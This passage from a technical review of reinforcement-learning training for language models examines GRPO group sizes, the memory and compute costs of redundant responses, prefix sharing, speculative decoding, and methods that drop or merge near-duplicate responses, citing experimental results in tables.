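When prompts are scarce, a program can return to each one later with an updated policy instead of drawing a larger group of responses at once. In the same study, Tan and colleagues repeated small sets of prompts while keeping the total amount of training data fixed. Up to 25 repetitions did no significant harm, but 100 caused overfitting.

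*Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports GRPO runs in which extra responses brought uneven gains. A 1.5-billion-parameter model reached a peak accuracy of 41.3% after about 2 million responses with groups of 16 per prompt, and 44.0% after 16 million with groups of 128. For an 8-billion-parameter model, increasing the group size from 16 to 64 raised the peak only from 47.1% to 47.3%, and reaching it took 2.5 times as many responses.

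Small groups have also done well outside language models. In classical reinforcement-learning environments, *Learning Without Critics?* (2025) found that groups of eight generally beat larger groups of up to 128, and mostly still did when the number of training iterations was equal. But these groups came from parallel runs of an environment, which are a poor comparison for repeated answers to one prompt.

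### More prompts or more responses

Koyluoglu's tests of prompt selection provide the most direct comparison of prompts with responses. Each run lasted 250 updates, and several used the same total number of responses per update but divided it among different numbers of prompts. The table gives accuracy on held-out mathematics problems, which was 37.5% before training. The last column shows results for the selection method that favours prompts likely to give mixed rewards.

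| Responses per update | Prompts × responses | Random prompts | Selected prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 × 4 | 40.95% | 39.59% |
| 32 | 8 × 4 | 39.84% | 40.77% |
| 32 | 4 × 8 | 40.70% | 40.49% |
| 64 | 16 × 4 | 40.48% | 41.12% |
| 64 | 8 × 8 | 40.24% | 42.25% |
| 64 | 4 × 16 | 41.64% | 41.31% |
| 128 | 32 × 4 | 40.87% | 42.94% |
| 128 | 16 × 8 | 41.43% | 42.30% |
| 128 | 8 × 16 | 41.45% | 42.25% |
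| 128 | 4 × 32 | 41.59% | 42.53% |

With random prompts, four prompts with many responses each did best at every budget that allowed a choice, although the simple variance formula predicts the opposite. Koyluoglu's explanation is that random prompts often give silent groups, which can be avoided only by drawing more responses per prompt. Selected prompts usually give mixed rewards with only four responses, so the program can use the rest of its budget on more prompts. With selected prompts, the best division of 128 responses per update was 32 prompts with four responses each.

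However, Koyluoglu ran each setting only twice, and the reported uncertainty in the average effect of selection implies a standard error of roughly 0.8 points for the difference between two settings. The 0.7-point gap between 4 × 32 and 32 × 4 with random prompts and the reversed 0.4-point gap with selected prompts are both smaller than this, so neither is convincing on its own.

With random prompts, training on 16 responses per update raised accuracy by 3.4 points over the untrained model. Increasing that to 128 responses added at most another 0.6 points.

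The learning rate made a larger difference than any of these divisions. With four random prompts and four responses each, doubling the best learning rate lowered accuracy from 40.95% to 36.89%, below the accuracy without training. A comparison of group sizes at a single learning rate could therefore easily favour whichever size suits that rate.

### Hard prompts with rare successes

Large groups are most useful when the policy rarely produces a good response. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) compares a problem that the model first solves on its second attempt with one that it first solves on its tenth. A group of two to four is enough for the first problem, but on the second, all the responses in a group of eight would fail and provide no learning signal.

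If the policy solves a problem 5% of the time, the chance of at least one success is 34% with 8 responses, 56% with 16 and 96% with 64. If the first success is the tenth or fiftieth response, it can add more than all the earlier ones together, even if they were nearly identical. Bay and Yearick's group-size law also assigns the largest groups to very hard and very easy prompts.

Wu and colleagues object that training can spread the same attempts over time. Visiting a prompt eight times, with two responses each time, is at least as likely to produce a correct answer as visiting it once with sixteen, provided that the policy gets no worse between visits. This is true when the total number of responses is equal, but in their main experiments groups of two used an eighth as many responses, so the hard problems got fewer attempts.

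Spreading the attempts over many small groups also reduces the weight of a success. Suppose 64 attempts produce one correct answer. In a single group of 64, the factor in front of the difference between correct and incorrect gradients is $\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{64}\times\tfrac{63}{64}}$, or 0.124. In 32 groups of two, the factor is 0.5 for the group with the correct answer and 0 for the others, which averages to 0.016. GRPO therefore gives the same success about eight times as much weight in the large group. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the ratio would be about two.

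A program can use different group sizes for different prompts. Kim and colleagues' Pilot-Commit method first draws a few responses to three times as many prompts as it needs. It keeps the prompts with 12.5% to 75% of these responses correct, and draws the remaining responses only for them. The range extends further towards hard prompts because prompts tend to become easier during training. A prompt that the model occasionally solves is moving towards an even mix of right and wrong answers, while one that it nearly always solves has already passed that point.

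With 64 or 128 responses per prompt, ordinary GRPO needed 1.5 to 1.9 times as many responses as Pilot-Commit to reach the same accuracy, compared with 1.0 to 1.4 times as many with 16 per prompt.

The lower limit still excludes most prompts that the policy very rarely solves. When the first stage draws 32 responses, a prompt needs at least four correct ones to continue, and a prompt that the policy solves 5% of the time has only about a 7% chance of reaching four. Pilot-Commit postpones these prompts until the next pass through the data, so its savings come mainly from moderately difficult prompts.

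## What redundant responses cost in memory and computation

A response that adds almost nothing to what the model learns takes as much memory and computation as any other response of the same length. Generating, scoring and training on a response use the hardware differently, so a near-duplicate can take much more memory or computation in one phase than in another.

### Generating, scoring and updating

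Generation is slow because the model must run once for every token. Each run does little arithmetic and spends most of its time reading the model's weights from memory. One reading serves every response in the batch, so an extra response adds less time than its length suggests, until the batch is large enough to use the processor fully. Gholipour and colleagues point out that the update usually has to wait for the longest responses. A near-duplicate of ordinary length may well finish during that wait.

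Scoring time depends on the source of the reward. Comparing a final answer with the known answer takes almost no time. A reward model has to process every response once, and a language-model judge or a set of code tests can take long enough to delay the update.

In the update, the program already has all the tokens, so it can process them together. A forward pass computes their probabilities, and a backward pass works back through the layers to find the gradient. GRPO often needs two more forward passes, one for the policy that generated the responses and one for the reference model.

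Which phase takes longest depends on the lengths of the prompts and responses. Gholipour and colleagues found that generation took 49% of the time in a training step, or 58% with long written-out reasoning, and they cite earlier measurements of 70% to over 90%. *DualKV* (2026), which proposes a faster update for long prompts, reports that the update took longest for a 30-billion-parameter model with prompts of up to 8,192 tokens and 32 responses per prompt. Generation took 214 of the 5,284 seconds in a step, the two extra forward passes took 954, and the update took 4,115. This is an extreme case, partly because the standard code had to split each sequence across four GPUs to fit it in memory.

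### What fills the memory

*Cut Your Losses in Large-Vocabulary Language Models* (Wijmans, Huval and colleagues, 2024) explains that generation needs the probabilities for only one token position at a time. The program keeps only the keys and values of earlier tokens, which are the vectors later tokens use to take in information from them. Training has to keep many more intermediate results, called activations, for the backward pass. It also needs the logits, the scores for every vocabulary entry, at every position in every response. The update therefore uses more memory than generation.

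| Stored during the update | Size | Grows with the number of responses held at once? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | One number per parameter | No |
| Gradient | One number per parameter | No, because the program adds all responses into one total |
| Optimiser state | Usually two running averages per parameter, often with a precise copy of the weights | No |
| Activations | Many numbers per token in every layer | Yes |
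| Logits | One number per vocabulary entry for every token | Yes |

In a common setup, the first three rows take 16 bytes per parameter. For a model with 8 billion parameters, that is 128 GB, usually spread over several GPUs, regardless of how many responses the program trains on.

The logits are easy to calculate. Sixteen responses of 1,000 tokens, with a vocabulary of 150,000 and four bytes per score, need

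$$16\times1{,}000\times150{,}000\times4=9.6\text{ billion bytes}$$

or 9.6 GB if the program holds them all at once. If fourteen of the responses are near-duplicates, they account for 8.4 GB of this. The real peak can be higher, because several tables of this size exist at the same time during the backward pass, according to *Entropy Regularization* (2026).

Wijmans and colleagues estimated that such tables take up 40% of training memory for Phi 3.5 Mini (vocabulary of about 32,000), 65% for Llama 3 8B (128,000), and 89% for Gemma 2 2B (256,000). These estimates assume that 16 GPUs share the weights and that the program recomputes most activations instead of storing them.

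Most of this memory is avoidable. The log-probability of a token is its score minus the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated scores of all tokens in the vocabulary. A program can compute the scores in small blocks, add each block's exponentiated scores to a running sum, discard the block, and recompute it in the backward pass. This way, Wijmans and colleagues cut the memory for Gemma 2's loss from 24 GB to 1 MB without slowing training. They tested the method on ordinary next-token training, but DPO and GRPO also need only the log-probabilities of the tokens in the responses. A simpler version processes 512 positions at a time, which would reduce the 9.6 GB to about 0.3 GB. Activations would then account for most of the memory that grows with the number of responses.

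### Gradient accumulation

With gradient accumulation, the program does not have to hold all sixteen responses in memory at once. It runs the forward and backward passes on one or a few responses, adds the resulting gradient to a running total, and discards their activations and logits before moving on. The optimiser updates the weights only after the last batch. Processing one response at a time cuts the logits in the example from 9.6 GB to 0.6 GB and reduces the activations in the same proportion. For GRPO, the gradient stays the same apart from rounding, because the program can compute all the advantages before the first batch.

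Gradient accumulation prevents near-duplicates from filling the memory, but the program still spends time on each of them. Splitting a batch into sixteen small passes also takes longer than processing it at once. The amount of arithmetic is the same, but the program reads the weights sixteen times, and a short response may leave much of the processor idle. The loss is smaller with long texts. In *PrefixFlow*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) trained on sequences of 12,288 tokens one at a time, because arithmetic was already the limit and larger batches mainly used more memory.

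### Group losses without the whole group in memory

Gradient accumulation is harder when the loss compares the responses with one another. In the all-pairs version of group-wise DPO, the loss averages over every pairing of a good response with a bad one. The gradient for each response depends on the scores of the others, so a direct implementation keeps the whole group's activations in memory until the backward pass.

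Leng and colleagues avoid this by splitting the calculation in two. Let $u_i=\beta\,h(y_i)$ be the scaled log-probability ratio of response $i$. By the chain rule, the gradient of a group loss $\mathcal L$ is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal L=\sum_i c_i\,\nabla_\theta u_i,\qquad c_i=\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial u_i}$$

The program first computes every $u_i$ in a forward pass that stores no activations, and uses them to compute the coefficients $c_i$. It then treats the coefficients as constants and runs the forward and backward passes for one response at a time. Activation memory stays roughly constant as the group grows, but each response needs one extra forward pass.

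Training on each good–bad pair separately also saves memory, but it requires more computation. A group with eight good and eight bad responses has 64 pairs, so the model has to process 128 responses instead of sixteen. In Leng and colleagues' main experiments, the direct implementation exceeded the memory of 80 GB GPUs, while the two-step method could train on groups of sixteen. In a small test where both methods fit in memory, their gradients had a cosine similarity of at least 0.96. Leng and colleagues attribute the difference to 16-bit rounding and the order of the calculations.

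The larger groups brought a modest benefit. With labels from a reward model, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 averaged between 50.9% and 52.0% on fifteen benchmarks with the four group losses, compared with 50.5% for DPO on only the best and worst responses. In a separate test of group size, most of the gains levelled off after eight responses. These responses came from a pool of sixteen models. A group sampled from a single policy would probably contain more repetition, so the gains might level off sooner.

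### Computing the prompt once

Ordinary training code puts a copy of the prompt in front of each response and processes every copy. In standard language models, a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the prompt's activations are the same whichever response follows.

Wang and Hegde (2024), in *Accelerating Direct Preference Optimization with Prefix Sharing*, put the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response into one sequence. They block the rejected response from drawing on the chosen one and number its positions as if it came directly after the prompt. The log-probabilities are then the same as before. With a 1,000-token prompt and two 200-token responses, ordinary DPO processes $2\times1{,}200=2{,}400$ tokens, and the shared version processes $1{,}000+2\times200=1{,}400$. If time were proportional to tokens, training would be 1.71 times as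 fast. For a prompt of $p$ tokens and responses of $c$ tokens, the ideal speedup is

$$\frac{2(p+c)}{p+2c}$$

which is always below 2.

Wang and Hegde measured the speedup on six preference datasets. The table compares it with the formula's value for each dataset's median ratio of prompt length to response length. The last column shows the speedup when both methods also use packing, which puts several short examples into one sequence.

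| Dataset | Median tokens, prompt and response | Prompt length ÷ response length | Ideal speedup | Measured | Measured with packing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 409 | 0.42 | 1.17 | 1.11 | 1.17 |
| Capybara | 1,160 | 1.59 | 1.44 | 1.42 | 1.34 |
| HH-RLHF | 186 | 2.15 | 1.52 | 1.07 | 1.41 |
| MetaMath-DPO | 872 | 3.91 | 1.66 | 1.38 | 1.57 |
| Tulu-HelpSteer | 775 | 6.34 | 1.76 | 1.47 | 1.48 |
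| TLDR | 416 | 11.14 | 1.85 | 1.12 | 1.35 |

The gain on UltraFeedback is small because its responses are usually longer than its prompts. HH-RLHF and TLDR have relatively long prompts, but their texts are short overall, so fixed overhead such as reading the weights takes up a larger share of the time. Packing recovers part of the speedup lost to this overhead.

Sharing the prompt also leaves the gradient unchanged. Each response contributes a gradient to the prompt's keys and values. The backward pass through the prompt is linear in these gradients, so summing them and running that pass once gives the same result as running it separately for each response and summing the results. *Prefix Grouper* (2025) proves this for GRPO, though small rounding differences remain in practice.

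Sharing a prompt across a group of $G$ responses can save more than sharing it across a pair. If the prompt has $P$ tokens and each response has $R$, sharing reduces the number of tokens by a factor of $G(P+R)/(P+GR)$. For sixteen responses of 1,000 tokens each, the factor is 6 with an 8,000-token prompt but only 1.09 with a 100-token prompt.

*DualKV* reports results for an 8-billion-parameter model with prompts of up to 8,192 tokens. With four responses in each pass, sharing the prompt made the update 1.63 times as fast and reduced the memory reserved on each GPU from 106 to 81 GiB. The freed memory made room for eight responses per pass, which raised the speedup to 2.09 times. Sharing each prompt among eight responses instead of four is enough to explain the further gain. The whole training step, including generation, became 1.66 times as fast.

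Li and colleagues found an even larger effect on questions with long retrieved passages, where the prompt made up about 95% of the text. The update became 6.1 times as fast, and the whole step became 1.90 times as fast. But in the mathematics and code data they examined, the prompt was only 2% to 8% of the text. Even when the prompt made up 17% of the text, with 128 responses per prompt, the update was only 1.17 times as fast.

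### Openings that several responses share

Some responses also share their first words. A program can arrange them as a tree, with the prompt as the trunk and a new branch wherever two responses first differ. *AREAL-DTA* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains on such a tree one branch at a time. It follows the tree to the end of one response, runs the backward pass through the part that only this response uses, discards that part, and returns to the last fork. It runs the backward pass through a shared stretch only after finishing all the branches that follow it. The memory needed therefore depends on the longest path, not on the size of the whole tree.

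On τ²-bench, in which a model holds long conversations and uses tools, merging the shared text reduced the number of tokens by a factor of 9.43. Training on one GPU became up to 8.31 times as fast, and peak memory fell by more than half for the smallest model. The whole process, including generation, was 2.28 times as fast for an 8-billion-parameter model and 1.28 times as fast for a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Most of the shared text was there by design, since every conversation starts with the same instructions and each later turn repeats the earlier ones.

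On GSM8K's school mathematics problems, merging reduced the number of tokens by a factor of only 1.09, even counting the shared prompts. The tree method ran at 0.62 to 0.86 times the speed of ordinary training for the three smaller models and 1.09 times for the largest. Yet on the same benchmark, sixteen answers from the finished Olmo 3 models counted as only about 1.3 different ones. The two studies used different models, but the contrast suggests that answers with similar meanings offer little to merge.

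If two responses start with different tokens, prefix sharing saves nothing beyond the prompt, even when they mean the same thing. "Hang a mirror opposite the window" and "You could hang a mirror opposite the window" end in the same words, but the program can't reuse the activations for those words, because each token's activations depend on everything before it. Responses that start the same way also share little if they soon diverge. For example, if two responses that have matched so far always have a 95% chance of matching on the next token, they share an average of $0.95/0.05=19$ tokens, which is less than 2% of a 1,000-token response.

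### Faster generation from earlier responses

Repeated passages in the middle of a response can still speed up generation because they are easier to guess. In speculative decoding, a fast method guesses the next few tokens, and the model then checks all the guesses in one run. Most of the time goes into reading the weights, so checking eight tokens takes little longer than producing one.

*SRT* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) takes its guesses about the next tokens from earlier responses to the same prompt. The program stores these responses in a tree, with a count of how often each continuation occurred. While writing a new response, it finds the longest run of recent tokens that also appears in the tree and proposes the most frequent continuations. The match can begin anywhere, so an earlier response with a different opening can still help once the new response reaches a passage they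 share, but a paraphrase with no run of words in common can't.

In the simplest case, the tree proposes a single next token. The program accepts it with the probability $q$ that the current policy gives it, and otherwise draws from the remaining tokens in proportion to their probabilities. Every token then keeps the probability it had under the policy. Generation is faster when the policy is more predictable. If $q$ is 0.9 for each of eight proposed tokens, one run of the model yields 6.1 tokens on average, compared with 2.0 if $q$ is 0.5.

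Chang and colleagues tested the method on mathematics problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. With GRPO, generation time fell from 31.8 to 15.4 seconds per step, and total step time fell from 42.9 to 26.2 seconds. With DAPO, generation time fell only from 44.1 to 31.5 seconds. Poor guesses can add more time than they save. SuffixDecoding, an existing method not designed for reinforcement learning, raised the DAPO time to 62.5 seconds. *NgramRL* (2026) also drafts from earlier responses and reports that the policy accepts more of the guesses as training proceeds. The gains were largest for structured output, where fixed keywords and boilerplate recur.

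Good guesses can also come from a small draft model instead of a cache of old responses. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) describes large training runs that used a draft model and updated it along with the policy. Generation became about twice as fast, and the whole process became 1.7 times as fast. With either source, the program still has to train on every near-duplicate it generates.

Some versions also change what the policy produces. *SPEC-RL* (2025) starts from the model's response from the previous pass through the data and keeps as much of its beginning as the current policy accepts. *EfficientRollout* (2026) points out that this does not sample exactly from the policy. After rejecting an old token, SPEC-RL doesn't correct the probabilities for its replacement, and its best-performing setting accepts old tokens more readily than the exact rule allows. That setting favours text the model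 has already written, so it could make new responses even more repetitive.

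## Removing redundant responses before the update

Sharing prompts and guessing tokens reduce the compute each near-duplicate requires, but the program still trains on all of them. It can instead drop some responses after scoring, before the update. Dropping exact copies can leave the gradient unchanged, but dropping other responses changes what the model learns, depending on which ones the program drops and how it weights the rest.

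### Merging exact copies

Suppose a group of $G$ responses contains only $K$ different texts, and text $k$ has multiplicity $m_k$. Copies have the same score gradient, and a consistent scorer gives them the same reward. The program can therefore add their terms together:

$$g=\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}A_i\,s_i=\frac1G\sum_{k=1}^{K}m_k\,A_k\,s_k$$

The program runs one forward and backward pass for each of the $K$ distinct texts, instead of one for each of the $G$ responses, and multiplies each text's loss by the number of times the text appears. The gradient stays the same as long as the program calculates the advantages from all $G$ responses.

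Suppose the fourteen mirror responses in the kitchen example are word-for-word identical and get a reward of 6, while the cabinet doors get 9 and the black ceiling gets 0. The table shows the total weight on each text's score gradient, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation and the group size.

| Text | Copies | Merged, with multiplicity weights | Copies dropped, new mean | Copies dropped, old mean |
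|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | 14 | 2.62 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| Cabinet doors | 1 | 3.19 | 4.00 | 3.19 |
| Black ceiling | 1 | −5.81 | −5.00 | −5.81 |
| Sum | 16 | 0 | 0 | −2.44 |

The weights in the first column are the same as those from all sixteen responses, and the mirror text gets 45% of the upward push. If the program drops the copies and recalculates the mean from the three remaining texts, that share falls to 20%. If it drops the copies but keeps the old mean, the share is 6% and the weights no longer add up to zero, so the update also pushes down whatever the three texts have in common.

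Dropping copies without the weights changes the objective because the number of copies reflects the policy's probabilities. A text with probability $\pi(y)$ occurs $G\pi(y)$ times in a group on average. Without the weights, it counts once if it occurs at all, which happens with probability $1-(1-\pi(y))^G$. In a group of sixteen, a text with probability 0.9 then counts about once on average instead of 14.4 times, while a text with probability 0.01 counts 0.15 times instead of 0.16. The update no longer follows the gradient of expected reward, because common responses have lost most of their weight. Methods that reward unusual responses are designed to make a similar change.

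Merging identical responses saves little when responses are long. Even if two responses had a 99% chance of matching at every token, only about one pair in 23,000 would match on all of the first 1,000 tokens.

Merging duplicates can shorten training when copies are common, though this evidence comes from outside preference training. In *Mitigating the Burden of Redundant Datasets via Batch-Wise Unique Samples*, Crisostomi, Caciolai and colleagues (2023) trained models to label names and other entities in requests to a conversational assistant. They filled each batch with different texts and weighted each text by its count. On proprietary data, training time fell by 46.5% on average, and the accuracy score changed by no more than 0.1%. Leaving out the weights made little difference, which they attribute to keeping the pretrained part of the network frozen. In a simpler network without pretraining,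 the weighted version trained 22.8% faster than the unweighted one.

Merging duplicates doesn't help DPO if it pairs the highest-reward response with the lowest, since copies don't change those two rewards. Copies do affect Xiao and colleagues' rule, which uses a response two standard deviations below the mean as the rejected one. In the table's example, the standard deviation is 1.67 with the copies and 3.74 without them.

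### One response in place of several similar ones

Near-duplicates have slightly different score gradients, so merging them is only an approximation. If the program picks one of fourteen paraphrases at random and gives it a weight of fourteen, the update is still right on average, but it is noisier. Averaging fourteen independent responses would divide the variance between them by fourteen, but using one response with fourteen times the weight doesn't reduce it at all. Any odd phrase in the chosen paraphrase also gets fourteen times the weight. This noise could be considerable, since Gong and colleagues found that gradients varied far more within prompts than between them.

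Always picking the first or shortest paraphrase would also add a bias. A loose similarity threshold would merge a right answer with a wrong one if they differ only in the dose of a drug. Merging only responses with the same reward can reduce that risk.

### Distinct solutions in rejection sampling

An early test of deduplication used rejection sampling, which draws many responses, keeps the correct ones and fine-tunes a model on them. In *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) drew 100 solutions to each training problem in GSM8K. They discarded solutions with wrong answers or calculations, then kept one solution for each distinct list of equations, regardless of wording. Lists with the same equations in a different order counted as distinct.

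With 100 samples per problem, LLaMA-7B produced an average of 53.3 correct solutions, of which only 5.25 were distinct. The number of distinct solutions grew slowly with the number of samples, from 1.17 with one sample to 2.20 with 12 and 3.94 with 50. The 33-billion-parameter model produced more correct solutions, 88.7 per problem, but only 2.78 distinct ones. Fine-tuning on the distinct solutions raised the smaller model's accuracy from 35.9% to 41.7%, while the larger model's barely changed, from 54.6% to 54.5%.

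Yuan and colleagues also trained models on all the correct solutions, including duplicates. Accuracy was similar, but deduplicated data gave better results for three of the four models and took much less time to train on. Removing duplicates without weighting the remaining solutions by how often they had appeared therefore did no harm here. However, the models were fine-tuned only on correct answers, with no comparison between good and bad responses.

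Few studies seem to test deduplication in preference training directly. The closest ones compare texts or embeddings as part of a larger selection method and do not isolate the effect of multiplicity weights.

### Skipping silent groups

DAPO's dynamic sampling replaces silent groups, which loses no reward signal but requires extra generation. If a share $q$ of groups is silent, DAPO must generate an average of $1/(1-q)$ groups for each usable one. Koyluoglu measured a silent share of 48% with eight responses per prompt, which would require 1.9 groups for each usable one. In tests by Yang and colleagues on Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems with diagrams, DAPO took 28.1 hours and plain GRPO took 29.7. Average accuracy on four other benchmarks was almost the same, at 51.35% for DAPO and 51.32% for GRPO. DAPO also changes other parts of GRPO, such as the upper clipping limit, so this comparison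 doesn't isolate the effect of skipping silent groups.

Dynamic sampling doesn't remove repeated responses within a group, so a group with fifteen copies of a correct answer and one wrong answer goes into the update unchanged.

### Selecting by reward

Xu, Savani and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Rollouts are Useful*, propose policy optimisation with down-sampling (PODS). It draws $n$ responses, trains on the subset of $m$ whose rewards have the largest variance, and recalculates the advantages from that subset. The best subset consists of the $k$ highest rewards and the $m-k$ lowest for some $k$, so the program only has to sort the rewards and try each $k$. This works because replacing a chosen response with an unchosen one that is farther from the chosen set's mean, on the same side, never lowers the variance.

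With rewards of 0 and 1, PODS keeps equal numbers of correct and incorrect responses when possible. If 8 of 64 responses are correct and PODS keeps 16, it keeps all 8 correct responses and 8 of the 56 incorrect ones. This raises the group's factor $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)}$ from 0.33 to 0.5, so PODS also increases the weight of uneven groups.

PODS can keep duplicate responses. When it selects four responses from the kitchen example in the table, it keeps the one about the cabinet doors, the one about the black ceiling and two identical ones about the mirror.

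Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of competition problems. In a single-GPU test, plain GRPO drew sixteen responses per problem and trained on all of them, while PODS drew 64 and trained on sixteen. In an eight-GPU test, both methods generated the same number of responses, but PODS trained on only a quarter of them. They report in their conference abstract that PODS reached plain GRPO's peak accuracy at least 1.7 times as fast in every setting. Keeping only the highest-reward responses can do much worse, because the policy then gets no negative feedback.

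CPPO, a method by Lin and colleagues, keeps the responses whose advantages are largest in absolute value. If fourteen correct responses each have an advantage of +0.38 and two incorrect ones each have −2.65, CPPO set to keep two responses would keep both incorrect ones, even if they were copies of each other.

Goel and Li (2026), in *Speeding up RL with high-leverage samples*, explain why it can be reasonable to drop most of the common outcome when rewards are 0 or 1. Let $p$ be the probability of a correct response. Since $\pi(y)\,s(y)=\nabla\pi(y)$, the average score gradient of correct responses is

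$$\mathbb E[s\mid r=1]=\frac1p\sum_{y:\,r(y)=1}\pi(y)\,s(y)=\frac{\nabla p}{p}$$

For incorrect responses, the average gradient is $-\nabla p/(1-p)$. Correct or incorrect responses alone therefore give, on average, the direction that raises the success rate, and the rarer kind has the larger average gradient. Goel and Li assume that both kinds are equally noisy, in which case the value of a response is proportional to the square of its GRPO advantage. At $p=0.1$, one success has the same value as 81 failures.

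The program keeps the smallest set of responses that reaches a chosen share of the group's total value. In tests with Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems, every run with this rule scored at least as well as the runs that trained on all the responses.

The argument fails for graded rewards. If we average the score gradient over responses with a reward of 6, it points towards producing more such responses, which may or may not raise the expected reward. Goel and Li acknowledge that dropping responses by reward biases the gradient when rewards are graded. This is a serious limit for preference training, where rewards usually come from a reward model.

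### One correct and one incorrect response

BPPO keeps only the shortest correct and shortest incorrect response from each group. It trains only on the opening of each response, up to half the average response length. It skips groups whose responses are all correct or all incorrect, and fills the batch with pairs from more prompts.

The method relies on overlap between the gradients of responses with the same outcome. *BPPO* drew sixteen responses per GSM8K problem from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct at temperatures of 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0. It kept only the 10 to 100,000 largest entries of each response's gradient, then compared the similarity of responses to the same prompt with that of responses to different prompts. When one response was correct and the other incorrect, the ratio of these similarities was low and negative. Part of this contrast may come from the measurement, because if the gradients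 include the advantages, advantages of opposite sign would make similar score gradients look opposed.

BPPO calculates advantages from the full group but does not weight each retained response by the number of responses it represents. With fourteen correct and two incorrect responses, the retained pair has advantages of +0.38 and −2.65. These do not sum to zero, so the update also lowers the probability of whatever the two responses share. On a prompt with two correct and fourteen incorrect responses, the imbalance is reversed, so the effects may partly cancel across a batch.

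The table gives accuracy and speed relative to GRPO, with sixteen responses per prompt. CPPO and both versions of BPPO trained on two responses per prompt. Each test used a different model. Geo3K is another name for Geometry3K.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH | Geo3K |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 76.57% | 46.01% | 48.87% |
| CPPO | 76.85%, 4.65× | 46.19%, 5.25× | 49.43%, 2.49× |
| Shortest pair, full responses | 76.48%, 5.20× | 46.14%, 5.62× | 49.75%, 2.57× |
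| BPPO, openings only | 75.92%, 5.90× | 45.61%, 6.08× | 48.93%, 2.73× |

These accuracies are averages of three runs with standard deviations of 0.15 to 0.85 points, so most of the differences could be due to chance. The method of choosing the pair had little effect on accuracy as long as it was the same for correct and incorrect responses. On GSM8K, pairing a random correct response with a random incorrect one gave 76.83%, compared with 76.62% for the shortest of each, though the shortest pair cut the average response from 248 tokens to 159. Pairing the shortest correct response with the longest incorrect one reduced accuracy to 39.83%, because the model learned to keep its responses short even when this made them less accurate.

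*BPPO* notes that the method needs responses to divide clearly into correct and incorrect. A version for preference learning would need another way to define the pair.

### Comparing texts with the same advantage

Yang and colleagues' FastRL comes closest to deduplication in GRPO. It sorts a prompt's responses by advantage, then goes through those with the same advantage one at a time and drops any whose n-gram Jaccard similarity to an already kept response exceeds 0.2. This definition of a duplicate is very loose, since two solutions that share only a quarter of their combined n-grams count as redundant. FastRL also draws fewer responses per prompt later in training if it has been dropping many.

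The following results are for Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained on Geometry3K, with accuracy averaged over four other benchmarks.

| Responses kept | Accuracy | Speed relative to GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| All | 51.32% | 1× |
| Random 75% | 51.78% | 1.27× |
| Random 50% | 51.59% | 1.60× |
| Random 25% | 50.08% | 2.10× |
| One random response per advantage | 52.09% | 2.35× |
| FastRL | 52.63% | 2.14× |

Dropping half of the responses at random did no visible harm, so many were dispensable. Keeping one response for each advantage did better than random dropping and was faster. Comparing the texts added 0.54 points, but this benefit is uncertain because the number of test questions alone gives each average a standard error of about 0.5. With sixteen attempts per question, the FastRL model solved 77.2% of the questions, compared with 74.1% for GRPO, so pruning doesn't seem to have narrowed the range of problems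 the model could solve.

FastRL would need changes to work with a reward model. A reward model's scores seldom tie, so almost every response would have a different advantage, and FastRL would drop hardly any responses. Rounding the scores or grouping them into bands could solve this, but the width of the bands would be another setting to tune.

### Dropping successes the policy already favours

Deng, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *GRPODropout*, drop responses to preserve variety. They estimate how much response $i$ changes the policy's entropy, to first order, as

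$$h_i=\frac{A_i}{G}\big(-\log\pi(y_i\mid x)-H\big)$$

where $H$ is the entropy, estimated by the group's average of $-\log\pi$. The value is negative for a response that has a positive advantage and is more probable than usual. GRPODropout removes the responses with the most negative values until the estimated effect of the rest is no longer negative, then restores any that did not have a positive advantage. It uses log-probabilities per token, so that length does not decide the outcome.

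Removing only responses with positive advantages makes the remaining advantages sum to a negative number, the same problem as in the last column of the kitchen table. GRPODropout therefore subtracts the probability-weighted average of the remaining advantages from each of them. Qwen3-4B averaged 63.0% on ten benchmarks after plain GRPO, 65.9% after GRPODropout, and 16.0% after GRPODropout without the subtraction.

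The method outperformed GRPO by an average of 1.55 points across three model sizes. It saves little computation, because training still used 7.03 of every eight responses in groups that were not silent. But the 4-billion-parameter model's entropy on its training problems ended more than five times as high as with GRPO, and the share of problems it solved within 32 attempts on four mathematics competitions rose from 63.5% to 75.2%.

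GRPODropout is likely to remove correct copies of a text that occurs many times, because such a text usually has a high probability. It does not compare responses with each other, so it treats a single very probable response in the same way. All its tests used verifiable rewards.

### Clusters of responses for preference data

In *AMPO* (active multi-preference optimisation), Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2025) drew 32 responses to each UltraFeedback prompt from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and scored them with a reward model. The highest-scoring response became the chosen one, and a selection rule picked $k$ others to reject. The loss raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the whole selected set.

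They compared three ways to pick the rejected responses:

- Bottom-k takes the $k$ lowest scores.
- Coreset sorts the responses' embeddings into $k$ clusters and takes the lowest-scoring response from each.
- Opt-Select picks $k$ responses so that every low-scoring response has a rejected one nearby. It minimises the sum of each response's distance to the nearest rejected one, with weights of $\exp(\bar r-r_i)$ that grow as the score $r_i$ falls below the average $\bar r$.

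| Training | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4% | 26.9% | 7.93 |
| Best and worst response only | 47.6% | 34.6% | 7.51 |
| Bottom-k | 50.8% | 35.3% | 8.11 |
| Coreset | 52.4% | 39.4% | 8.12 |
| Opt-Select | 51.6% | 37.9% | 7.96 |

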